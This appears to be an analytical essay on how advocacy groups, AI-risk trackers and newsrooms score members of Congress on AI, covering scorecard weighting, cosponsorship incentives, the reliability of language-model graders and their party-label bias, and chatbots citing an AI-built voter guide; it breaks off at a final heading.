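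About half of the 2026 items came from the previous Congress, before some members had taken office. AJP Action set separate cut-offs for first-term members so that their short records would not keep them from very high or very low grades. These cut-offs are stricter. A returning House member with a total of zero gets a C, while a first-term member gets a D. At −1, the returning member still gets a C, but the first-term member gets an F. An A requires 57 percent of the maximum for returning members and 68 percent for first-term members. Maxine Dexter of Oregon, the only first-term House member to get an A, had the maximum of 19.

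A fairer method would divide each member's total by the most they could have earned, and leave the grade blank for anyone with very few chances to act. AJP Action did leave three members ungraded because they had joined during 2026. *Voting Record 118th Congress* (2024), from the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, includes ratings based on as little as one vote and warns against reading too much into them. Leaving the grade blank is safer, because campaigns can easily copy a percentage into a leaflet without the warning.

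Sums also tend to be more extreme for members who have had more chances to act. The two lowest-scoring senators in 2026, Jim Banks and John Curtis, had scores of −25 and −23, while most Republican senators were between −11 and −13. Both had been in the House in the previous Congress, so they probably had more items on which to lose points.

Changing the method made it hard to measure progress. AJP Action's *2026 Congressional Scorecards Are Out* (2026) credits public pressure and organising for the increase in House A grades from 4 to 30. This may be partly right, but an A had required 88 percent in 2024, and the 2026 version counted different evidence in a different way. To find out how much members had changed, the group would have to regrade the 2024 records under the 2026 rules.

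Two groups on the same side of an issue can rank the same senators in opposite order. IMEU Policy Project's *Senate Scorecard*, which counts only positive actions for Palestinian rights in 2023 and 2024, puts Peter Welch joint first with 10 points and gives Elizabeth Warren 7. AJP Action's findings for 2024 gave Warren a D and Welch an F. The two groups covered somewhat different periods, so their scoring rules may not explain the whole difference.

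### Two invented lawmakers and three sets of rules

Ames and Boyd are two fictional House members. A safety group has found four votes on AI, five letters to federal agencies, two positions members could endorse in public statements, and five bills they could cosponsor.

| Evidence | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| 4 votes | 4 right | 2 right, 2 wrong |
| 5 letters | 2 signed | 3 signed |
| 2 statements | 1 made | 2 made |
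| 5 bills | none cosponsored | 4 cosponsored |

For simplicity, the sums below treat every bill as being in C4IP's top category, all activity as recent, and every statement as a minor one worth half a point. They leave out AJP Action's curve for letters, and they list votes, letters, statements and bills in that order.

| Rules | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| C4IP | 4 + 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5 | 0 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 |
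| AJP Action 2024, House | 60 + 12 + 2.5 + 0 = 74.5% | 30 + 18 + 5 + 4 = 57% |
| AJP Action 2026 | 8 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 3 + 0 + 12 = 15 |

Ames finishes well ahead under the percentage, with a C to Boyd's F, but Boyd is ahead under either sum. Boyd's four cosponsorships are worth 4 points out of 100 in the percentage but supply 12 of the 15 points in AJP Action's later version. Switching from a percentage based mostly on votes to a sum shifts the advantage from members who vote consistently to members who do a lot.

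The ranking can reverse even within one scorecard. If Ames and Boyd were senators with the same records, AJP Action's 2024 weights would give Ames 30 + 8 + 20 + 0 = 58 percent, a D. Boyd would get 15 + 12 + 40 + 8 = 75 percent, which is a B in the printed version but has no grade on the website.

Either order can mislead, depending on what the votes were. If the four votes were as lopsided as the Senate's 99 to 1, Ames's perfect record would mean very little. If Boyd's two wrong votes were for overriding state AI laws without any federal safeguards to replace them, it would be odd to let four signatures make up for them. A group can guard against the worst errors by trying several reasonable sets of weights before it publishes. If two members keep changing places from one set to the next, they should get the same grade. The group should also print each member's votes and signatures next to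 the grade, so that readers who care mainly about one vote can find it.

### What a cosponsor's signature is worth

Adding a name to a bill takes little work, and if the bill never advances, the member never has to vote on it. A third fictional member, Hale, cosponsors all five bills and signs all five letters, then votes the wrong way all four times. Under AJP Action's 2026 points, Hale scores 15 + 5 − 8 = 12, more than Ames, who voted the right way every time.

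Groups often give credit for signatures because they want more of them. In a letter to Congress about its new scoring system, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it hoped to "build momentum" for its position on individual bills. Common Cause, which campaigns on voting rights and ethics in government, writes to every member of Congress asking them to cosponsor up to ten bills. *Common Cause's "Democracy Scorecard" Tracks Lawmaker Support for Pro-Democracy Bills in 118th Congress* (2024) reports that the group warns in these letters that it will publish each legislator's record and send it to its own 1.5 million members and the press before the election.

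Members of Congress have a reason to cooperate with groups that grade them, since they can publicize a good grade. The Office of Rep. Rob Menendez advertised his A from End Citizens United, a campaign finance group whose scorecard tracks votes and cosponsorships. Ben Cline, who had the highest House score in the first edition of C4IP's scorecard, hosts a copy of that edition on his official website. None of this is improper, and a group that needs cosponsors for a bill may be glad to give good grades in exchange. But the grade then partly measures how willing a member is to do what the group asks, and voters could easily mistake that willingness for conviction.

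In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel argued that members of Congress cosponsor bills mainly to tell colleagues something about them, and less to impress voters. Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young found in *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (1997) that having many cosponsors did little for a bill's chances. In *Commitment and Consequences* (2013), William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin concluded that when House members cosponsored a bill and later voted against it, colleagues became less willing to support those members' own bills. This penalty arises only if the bill gets a vote, so it does little to discourage insincere cosponsorship of bills that everyone expects to die.

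Some signatures carry more political risk than others, and the riskier ones are better evidence of commitment. The first Republican to cosponsor a bill on mandatory testing takes more of a risk than the thirtieth. Cosponsoring the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause AI development could attract opposition from a well-funded super PAC. C4IP weights bills by how much they would change policy, but a group that wants to know how committed members are should also consider the political risk of each signature. It could record the date of each signature and how many members of the same party had already signed.

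### Testing the remedies

Three changes to AJP Action's 2026 rules might deal with members like Hale. The first caps each member's total at 6 points for cosponsoring and 2 for letters. The second turns the 3 points for cosponsoring a bill into −3 if the member later votes against it. Assume Hale did this on two bills and Boyd on none. The third gives 6 points for leading a bill, twice as many as for cosponsoring one. Assume Ames introduced one bill.

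| Rule | Ames | Boyd | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJP Action 2026 points | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| With a cap on signatures | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| With a penalty for reversals | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| With 6 points for leading a bill | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| With all three | 16 | 8 | −6 |

The cap is the most useful of these now because it works even if Congress holds no further votes. It loses some information, since a member who cosponsors ten bills gets no more credit than one who cosponsors two, but the tenth signature rarely adds much. The 10 percent limit in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How They Voted Methodology* is much tighter, but if a safety group copied it, most of the grade would rest on very few votes. The group could instead set the cap just low enough that nobody can reach the top grade with signatures alone.

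Penalties for reversals are fair in principle but would rarely apply to AI now, because the main safety bills have not reached the floor. They can also punish honest members, because a bill's text can change between votes, as the KIDS Act's did, and a cosponsor could reasonably turn against a bill that had been weakened. Before deducting points, the group should compare the two texts and ask the member's office for an explanation.

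Extra credit for leading a bill makes sense because the lead sponsor usually has to negotiate the text and defend it. But a member can introduce a bill with no intention of pursuing it. C4IP's double rate for early cosponsors makes the extra credit easier to exploit, since someone who signs shortly before publication gets as much as the person who wrote the bill. A safety group should give extra points only to the named lead sponsor, and perhaps to a main partner from the other party.

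Scoring members on how far their bills advance would tend to penalize the minority party, because progress depends heavily on which party controls the chamber. A minority member might write an excellent bill on frontier models that the majority never takes up, and a safety group has no reason to mark that member down. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, an academic project that measures how successful members are at moving their own bills, calculates separate scores by issue. However, none of the 32 policy areas it uses for recent Congresses is AI, so a safety group would have to sort the bills itself.

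Work on amendments and at hearings is harder to fake. A member who drafts an amendment, as Suhas Subramanyam planned to do for the FRONTIER Act, has to engage with the text and answer colleagues' objections. At a hearing, a member can press a company about its safety tests or just read a prepared statement, so a group should score the member's questions and give no points for attendance. Points for hearings would mostly reward committee assignments, so the group should report this work separately from the main score, as it does with committee votes.

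Even with these changes, a scorecard needs to include some bills the group opposes. Otherwise a member can cosponsor both a testing bill and a bill to block state AI laws without losing points for the second. IMEU Policy Project's tally has this weakness because it counts only actions the group likes. C4IP and AJP Action both deduct points, which forces members to choose and the groups to state what they oppose.

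## Grading lawmakers' statements on AI risk with language models

Members of Congress who have never voted on a major AI bill have often talked about AI in speeches, interviews and online posts. A small group would need a long time to find and read these statements, but a language model can do a first pass cheaply. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe used this method and found about 20 members who took very advanced AI seriously. In November, Oz Amram used a similar method and counted 162 who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Opinion in Congress probably shifted in between, but the difference between the two counts doesn't measure that shift.

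### How Roe graded Congress for about $300

*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) used two language models in sequence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, collected quotes and wrote notes on the member's position. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales. The first measured how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The second measured concern about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole and not just to the United States. The third measured how far competition with China drove the member's views. A member got 0 on the China scale for never mentioning the country or thinking it irrelevant, 50 if competition with China was one motive among several, and 100 if it was the only motive and the member described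 an AI race as a serious concern.

Roe also used a technique that makes model scores steadier. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Normally the software picks one token, so the same question can produce a score of 90 on one run and 30 on the next. Roe instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

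score = Σ s × p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the model answers s. If the model puts 60 percent on 90 and 40 percent on 30, the member gets 66. That number is more stable than a single answer, but it hides the fact that the same quotes supported two very different readings. A group that copies the technique should have a person read every case where the likely answers are far apart.

Running the whole process costs roughly $300, or less than 60 cents per member. Roe published the quotes, notes and code. Roe checked many of the quotes against their sources and found very few errors, and spot-checked the scores, which seemed reasonable but noisy.

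Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, and Roe left them off the charts. For the rest, plotting AGI scores against ideology showed no obvious split between the parties. Most of the members with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats, although Roe thought the existential risk chart looked mostly like noise. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to talk about AI only in terms of China.

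### What the list of 21 members measured

Roe named 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Roe's notes on each member divide them into two groups with very different worries, despite the even party split.

| Main concern, from Roe's notes | Democrats | Republicans | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, at least in part | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mostly or only losing a race with China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

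A safety group that used the whole list to find allies would approach seven people who may want faster AI development. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, for instance, is among the six Republicans in the second row. The finding that awareness of AGI isn't partisan may well be right, but it is weak evidence about whether support for safety policy is partisan.

Some of the quotes are also weak evidence that a member takes AGI seriously, but a single scale puts those members on the same list as members with stronger quotes. Roe quotes Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which almost any politician could have said. The entry for Dan Crenshaw of Texas cites only a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. By contrast, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a one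 in a thousand chance that AI would end humanity.

Other statements are hard to classify even with the full quote. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, then added that the cat was out of the bag and there was now a race to win. Roe classed him as focused mostly on the race, though someone who read only the first half of the statement would call him a safety advocate. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked who should use them and under what rules. Roe classed her as mostly worried about China, but another careful reader might have read this as a call for regulation.

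Separate grades would avoid much of this confusion. A group could record whether a member worries about losing control of AI, about criminals or terrorists misusing it, and about falling behind China, and then record which policies the member supports. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned that people could use AI to create pandemics. A member can have that safety concern and still want to beat China or oppose a pause in development.

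### The AI Risk Record and DConAI

Amram built the AI Risk Record after failing to find a good tracker of statements by members of Congress about existential risk. It gives each member a letter grade, and an A or B means the member has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) reports that 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress meet that standard. The site also tracks positions on four safety-related policy topics. Amram publishes the rubric and plans weekly updates.

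Claude did all the initial grading. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and changed a few, but checked the House grades less thoroughly. That was a sensible use of limited time, but it means a House member's grade deserves less trust than a senator's. The uneven checking also complicates comparisons between the chambers. By Amram's count, 42 percent of senators have an A or B, compared with 28 percent of House members. Senators may be more concerned, but they also get more press coverage, which gives a model more to find.

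Errors in the House grades would probably inflate the number of members graded A or B. Most members fall below a B, so the model could wrongly move more people up than down. Suppose 96 members truly belonged at A or B, and the model misplaced one in ten of them and one in ten of everyone else. It would correctly find about 86 of the 96 and wrongly add about 34 of the other 339, for a published count of 120. Nobody has measured the real error rate, and Amram's light editing of the Senate grades suggests that it may be lower than one in ten.

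DConAI, a tracker similar to the AI Risk Record, appeared at about the same time. It covers a broader range of topics and charts how support has changed over time. Both trackers collect posts from X (formerly Twitter), which include short remarks that never appear in news stories. Amram believes DConAI's grades have had less human review, and has proposed merging the two projects. A merger would avoid duplicated work, but if the two teams first graded the same members separately, they could measure how often their grades agree.

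Even an accurate grade can make a small difference look important. While Chris Van Hollen was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, Amram pointed out that Van Hollen has an A and Schumer a B. Both senators have taken the risk seriously by the tracker's standard. If rerunning the model could turn an A into a B, a group shouldn't encourage people to choose a leader based on that difference.

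### Why the January and November counts differ

Roe and Amram asked different questions. A member who cared only about beating China to AGI could make Roe's list, but that alone would not show the concern about catastrophe that Amram graded. Amram also counted everyone with a B or better, while Roe named only the members who stood out. The first difference would tend to make Amram's count lower than Roe's and the second would make it higher, but the totals don't show how large either effect is.

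The trackers also covered different sets of members. Roe graded the Congress then sitting, while Amram graded the one that will convene on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Amram's count therefore leaves out some people on Roe's list and includes some who weren't in Congress in January. The trackers' searches differed as well. Amram collected Twitter data, which readers of Roe's post had suggested adding.

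But some of the increase must reflect real events. In September, people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm in Congress within days. Many members who had never had a reason to talk about extinction suddenly faced questions about it. A count of members who have ever made such a statement also tends to rise over time, because old statements stay on the record even if the member loses interest.

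To measure the change properly, someone could grade the quotes Roe saved in January under Amram's rubric, using the same model and the same human checks. The comparison should include only members who serve in both Congresses. Any remaining increase would then come from new statements or from a better search, and leaving out the Twitter posts would help separate the two. This would take little work, since Roe has already done the January research.

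### What statements can't establish

Members of Congress take less political risk by making a statement than by casting a vote. In September 2026, some House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They may have been sincere, but Johnson controlled the schedule, and they did not have to agree on which safeguards to pass. A commenter who works in politics warned on Roe's post that a member can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill to address it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse.

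Amram finds the Senate count encouraging and thinks Congress could act in 2027. But even if all 42 senators voted for the same safety bill, they would be 18 short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. They also might not agree on a bill, because senators who want a pause and senators who want voluntary testing can both truthfully say that AI poses catastrophic risks.

Statement grades would be more convincing if they predicted votes better than party does. A group could freeze its grades before the next contested AI vote and check afterwards how well they predicted it. Suppose 100 members of one party split evenly on a testing bill. Knowing their party leaves one bit of uncertainty about each member's vote. If the 50 with high grades vote 40 to 10 for the bill and the other 50 vote 40 to 10 against it, knowing the grade cuts the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. If both groups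 split 25 to 25, the grades add no information. No tracker has yet had a suitable vote for this test.

Missing quotes are even harder to interpret. The 151 members whom Roe left out may not care about AI, but they may also be new to Congress, sit on unrelated committees or have spoken mainly on local radio. Roe was right to leave them blank, but this affects the percentages, since 21 members are about 4 percent of all 535 seats and more than 5 percent of the members with usable quotes. A tracker should publish both figures. It should also list where it searched, so that a member's staff can see whether it missed a hearing or a newsletter.

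A different problem with broad rubrics is that they can give the same score to lawmakers who disagree about how to regulate frontier models. OpenPolicy AI, a website that scores senators from votes, sponsorships, committee actions and statements, uses five AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The indicators in the site's *Our Scoring Formula* include safety testing and incident reports, but also rural access, small businesses and the environment. Its *All Politicians* lists both Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads his party in the Senate, at 100 percent, with confidence of 66 percent for Hassan's score and 60 percent for Thune's. Because the indicators are so varied, a voter interested in safety would learn almost nothing from this tie.

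### How reliable model graders are

A model may give different answers to the same question even with a good rubric. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of chatbot answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Reaching the same verdict as 50 repeats with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 11 repeats on average.

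The pairs in this experiment were deliberately close in quality, so a model would probably be more consistent when comparing Beyer with a member who calls extinction risk a fantasy. Newer models may also be more consistent. But members near the line between a B and a C are close cases, and their grades determine the headline count. A group can find these members by grading everyone a dozen times and looking for grades that change.

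A model can give the same grade every time and still apply the rubric in a way no careful person would, so repeating the grading doesn't correct the error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two model graders with nine people on 300 responses. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two of them, so disagreement among them was unlikely to be the main reason where the models' grades differed from theirs.

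Party labels are one likely cause of consistent errors. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once with each of four names attached. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, while adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In the original experiment with human coders, only the names of the two parties at the extremes affected the labels, but the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels.

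GPT-4o, which Roe used for scoring, was one of the four models. Its agreement with the human coders was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.67 counts as poor. Agreement was much lower on statements with the Freedom Party's name (0.37) than on those with the centre-left party's (0.68). These statements were about Austrian immigration policy, and party may matter less on a newer subject like AI risk. But if GPT-4o could identify which members were Democrats, it could have created some of the party difference that Roe found in existential concern. Rescoring the statements without names or parties would test this.

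Information about a speaker can reverse a model's response. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked models how much they agreed with statements attributed to different sources. In one example that *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses, agreement with a statement for Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. A grader that reasoned this way about Congress might discount a conservative Republican's warning about AI because it seemed out of character. In a nonpartisan rating, accuracy matters most for members who depart from their party's usual position.

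### A sounder grading procedure

Every grade should come with the quote behind it, the date and a link to the original source. Hendrix and Jackson do this in their tracker of tech investigations that lawmakers have promised, and they also invite readers to report omissions. The quote should be long enough to include a second half like Westerman's, and the group should save a copy in case the member deletes the post. Few readers will use the links to check a grade, so the group also has to do some checking of its own.

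Blind grading means removing the member's name, party and state before anyone scores the quotes. This won't always hide the speaker. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has introduced his views on AI by mentioning his physics doctorate and his work on neural networks in the 1990s, and a model may recognise him from that. A group can measure how much this matters by repeating the Austrian experiment on its own data, attaching a false party label to each quote, grading it again and reporting how many grades changed.

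Two graders should then score every member without seeing each other's results. At least one should be a person, and if both have to be models, they should come from different companies. Another reason to use different companies is that Anthropic and OpenAI's president have given money to rival political groups. No evidence suggests that either company's model grades politicians to suit its maker, but a senator with a bad grade could raise that suspicion.

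The group should report how often the graders agreed, after allowing for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by luck. The two models in Yagubyan's experiment agreed 76 percent of the time, but because luck alone would have produced about 51 percent, kappa was only 0.51. The correction matters most when one grade is rare. If each grader put 5 percent of members in the top category at random, they would agree on about 90 percent of members and kappa would be zero. A tracker that advertised "90 percent agreement" would be reporting an achievement that two dice could match.

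When the graders disagree, a third person can decide, and the tracker can mark the grade as disputed. For the other grades, checking a random sample is better than checking only the famous members. If a reviewer checks 60 random House grades and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 5 percent. With 435 members, that could still leave about 20 wrong grades, which is a good reason to let members check the grades too.

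Before publishing its grades, a safety group should send each lawmaker their draft grade and the quotes behind it, with a deadline for replies. It should correct factual errors immediately. But an office that learns of a poor grade may respond with a new statement written to raise the grade. The group can add that statement, with its date and a note that the lawmaker supplied it after seeing the grade, and keep the earlier evidence.

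### How chatbots pass ratings to voters

Many voters will never visit a tracker's website. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some people were using AI to research their midterm ballots and even to choose candidates. The sources a chatbot uses therefore matter a great deal, and in 2026 one small website was surprisingly successful at becoming one.

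Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post tested several chatbots with questions about the election and published the results on October 30. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes their main figures. ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers. He was previously marketing chief of Rumble, a video service popular on the right.

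The site contained mistakes that a basic check would have caught. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to the Post's reporters. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed the wrong committee posts for several House members. A citation doesn't prove that a voter believed the answer or changed their vote because of it. But a careful nonprofit could spend months on its guide, only for chatbots to cite a site produced with little oversight instead.

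A chatbot may repeat a "B" without the rubric, the date or the warning that nobody checked it. A group that publishes grades can make this less likely by giving each lawmaker a plain web page that states the grade and its limits together, such as "B, from three statements, the latest in October 2026; no usable floor votes". It can also ask the main chatbots about a sample of lawmakers every few weeks and compare the answers with its own pages to find errors that voters may be seeing.

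Trackers that use chatbots for research can also pick up mistakes from AI-built sites. Claude did the searching for both Roe and Amram, and by October it was often linking to the Ballot Brief. A tracker could base a published grade on such a mistake, and other chatbots might then cite the tracker as confirmation. To prevent this, a group should accept only original sources as evidence, such as a transcript, a recording or the member's own account, and match each one to the right person and dates in office. Summaries, including those in other trackers, can help a researcher find a statement but shouldn't count towards the grade.

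## Two newsrooms classify Congress on AI

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted 256 members of Congress by their attitude to AI and concluded that their views now largely follow party lines. In September the magazine Newsweek scored nearly everyone in Congress and reported that partisan lines were blurring, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the two newsrooms chose to measure, though opinion may also have shifted over the summer. A safety group must also choose what its rating measures, and that choice alone can make the rating look partisan or bipartisan.

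### How NOTUS sorted 256 members

Mathur built a database of public statements and proposed bills, then put each member into one of three categories. Members were usually "critical" if they sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or made a wary statement, such as Senator Ron Wyden's warning that without new rules the executive branch could "run roughshod" over Americans' privacy. Members who argued for deregulation to advance AI were usually "positive", and those in between were "mixed". Mathur called the method inherently subjective.

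Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were classified as positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15 percent of each party fell into the opposite category. The article's party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, not 256, but a difference of one member hardly affects the percentages.

A more serious limit is that Mathur found too little material on more than half of the members of Congress to classify them. Members who choose to talk about AI probably hold stronger views than those who don't, so the split across all 535 seats may be smaller than the split among the members Mathur classified.

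The three camps also combine separate questions. Mathur's example of a positive member is Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wrote an article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure. The advocacy group ARI also wants easier permits, but it favours testing rules too. A member who adopted ARI's whole programme could therefore have ended up in any of the three camps, depending on which statements Mathur found.

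### What happened when members saw their labels

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Press staff for Democrats labeled "critical" also called, emailed and texted, mostly to complain that the word oversimplified a nuanced position. About a dozen Democrats moved out of that category as a result. Only one Democrat with a "positive" label objected. The only Republican office to ask for a change told NOTUS that its member was very positive about AI, not mixed.

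Dave Min of California was one of the Democrats whose classification changed. Mathur had marked him critical because he told a roundtable that, without proactive thinking about the challenges AI creates, he feared "a revolution on our hands". After the email, Min sent a statement that praised AI's exciting innovation and also mentioned safety and jobs, and Mathur switched him to "mixed".

The first label may well have been wrong. Min was worried about disruption, but he didn't name any rule he wanted or any use of AI he opposed. He got a new label by asking for it, and it is probably fairer. But the new statement was a poor reason for the change, because his office wrote it after seeing the first label and almost anyone in Congress could have signed it.

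Together, the requests from a dozen offices lowered the share of Democrats classified as critical by about nine points, from nearly 69 percent in the first version (about 92 of 134) to nearly 60 percent in the final one (about 80). This made Congress look less divided than Mathur had first judged it to be.

When complaints all run in one direction, correcting the labels can make individual labels more accurate but the totals less accurate. Suppose a rater wrongly marks ten mixed members as critical and ten critical members as mixed. Twenty labels are wrong, but the critical total is right. If only the first ten complain and the rater corrects their labels, ten labels are still wrong and the critical total is ten too low. A tracker that publishes totals should therefore recheck a random sample of the members who did not complain.

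Mathur took the messages as a sign that some Democrats were uncomfortable looking fully anti-AI. Campaign money is one possible reason. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the industry's election spending obviously affects members. The label "critical toward AI" may also have invited complaints because it sounds like hostility to a technology. An office could dispute a policy label like "wants more federal safeguards" only by denying that the member wants them.

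### Separating corrections from lobbying

A rater has to accept corrections without letting politicians decide their own ratings. Every member should have the same fixed period to comment, such as two weeks. Without a fixed deadline, offices with large press teams can keep pushing until the rater gives in, and members whose staff missed the first email are at a disadvantage.

The rater should then change a grade only if the office points out a clear mistake or supplies evidence from before the notice went out. A later statement can count in the next edition, once the rater has checked it against what the member did in the meantime. The same delay should apply to a member who responds to a poor grade by cosponsoring a testing bill, even if the group welcomes the support. If the group raises the grade immediately, other offices will learn to wait for their draft grades before acting.

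Finally, the rater should publish a log of every request, the evidence that came with it and the decision, including refusals. If NOTUS had published such a log, readers could have seen that nearly all the requests came from one party. Some staff will prefer to phone, so the rater should consider only written requests. Someone other than the original grader should decide them. If the group has ties to a super PAC, nobody who handles its spending or endorsements should be involved.

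Under these rules, a reviewer in Min's case would have checked whether the roundtable remark met the written definition of "critical". If it didn't, Min could have had the label corrected without making a new statement. If it did, the label would have stood until the next edition.

### Newsweek's separate scores

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scale from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). Newsweek used the votes, sponsored bills and public statements of each member of Congress to rate them on five subjects: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The parties' averages were close on every subject except data centers. *Media Monitor* also gives the averages for national security, where members of both parties leaned towards boosting AI to compete with China.

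| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1.97 | 3.64 | 1.67 | 42% |
| National security | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

A single score would have hidden this difference. But members can agree on national security without agreeing on safety, as with Roe's list, which mixed safety advocates with members focused on China. Newsweek found that no issue drove support for an aggressive AI buildout more than national security, according to another edition of *Media Monitor*.

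The parties' closeness on regulation is harder to believe. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, told NOTUS that Democrats tended to want heavier regulation, and Mathur found the same pattern across the database. Members who have said little may explain the difference. Newsweek covered 537 people, while Mathur found enough material on 256. If a rater gives members with thin records a score near the middle, the parties will look closer than they are. Suppose half of each party has spoken, with averages of 2 and 4, and the rater gives everyone else a 3. The party averages become 2.5 and 3.5, which halves the gap. Newsweek did leave at least one member without a score. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, explains that Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina was not scored because she had been in office only since July.

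Newsweek was also inconsistent about what counted as a booster. On October 30, Rouhandeh gave Senator Jon Husted's score as 3.2 and called his record on data centers mixed. Husted had welcomed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor but later sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Five days later, after he lost his seat, Newsweek listed him among the defeated boosters. The same article counted two boosters among five defeated Republican senators but gave the share as 60 percent instead of 40. The higher figure seems to include Graham, who had no score but had received more money from pro-AI groups than any other candidate. Donations show what donors hoped for, which may differ from what a senator has done. A group can avoid these problems by publishing its cut-offs in advance and leaving donations out of the score.

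Newsweek went on to report that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. Its main evidence was that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. That number means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 85 percent of House Republicans were boosters, about 13 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI records had no effect. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) raises a similar problem with campaign spending. One set of super PACs beat all 11 candidates it targeted, but most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. To show that anyone lost because of their AI record, Newsweek would have to compare boosters with other Republicans in similar districts.

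### Measuring how much a rating follows party

Partisan capture is easier to discuss with numbers attached. The simplest is the gap between the two parties' average scores. The gap doesn't show how much members of the same party differ, so a group should also calculate the share of the variation in scores that party explains:

share = p(1 − p)g² / V,

where p is the proportion of members who belong to one of the parties, g is the gap between the averages and V is the variance of all the scores (the average squared distance from the overall mean). A share of 0 means that party doesn't help to predict the score at all. A share of 1 means that the score only repeats the party label, as it would for a vote that divided exactly along party lines.

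The NOTUS figures allow a rough estimate. It scores critical as −1, mixed as 0 and positive as 1, leaves out the independents, and assumes that 14 percent of each party was in the opposite camp. The gap between the parties is then about half the width of the scale, and party explains about a third of the variation. With the dozen Democrats back in the critical camp, party explains about 37 percent. So even in a survey that found Congress dividing along party lines, most of the variation was between members of the same party.

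The share of variation in Newsweek's scores that party explains depends on how widely scores were spread within each party. If the parties were the same size and each had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on every subject, party would explain about 52 percent of the variation on data centers but only 9 percent on national security.

Averaging the subjects into one score can make a rating look surprisingly partisan. This example keeps the same spread and assumes that the parties differ by 0.5 on each of the four closer subjects and by 1.67 on data centers. If members' departures from their party's average are unrelated across subjects, party explains about 51 percent of the variation in the combined score. That is almost as much as for data centers alone, even though party explains only 9 percent on each of the other four subjects. Individual departures tend to cancel out in the average,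 but the party gaps don't because they all run in the same direction. If the departures were moderately correlated, at 0.3, the figure would fall to about 32 percent, still far above 9 percent.

A group should run this check on each subject before publishing, and can also run it on a pledge's list of signers. As with the ACLU's scores, a high share may only mean that the parties really disagree.

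### Why the choice of subject matters

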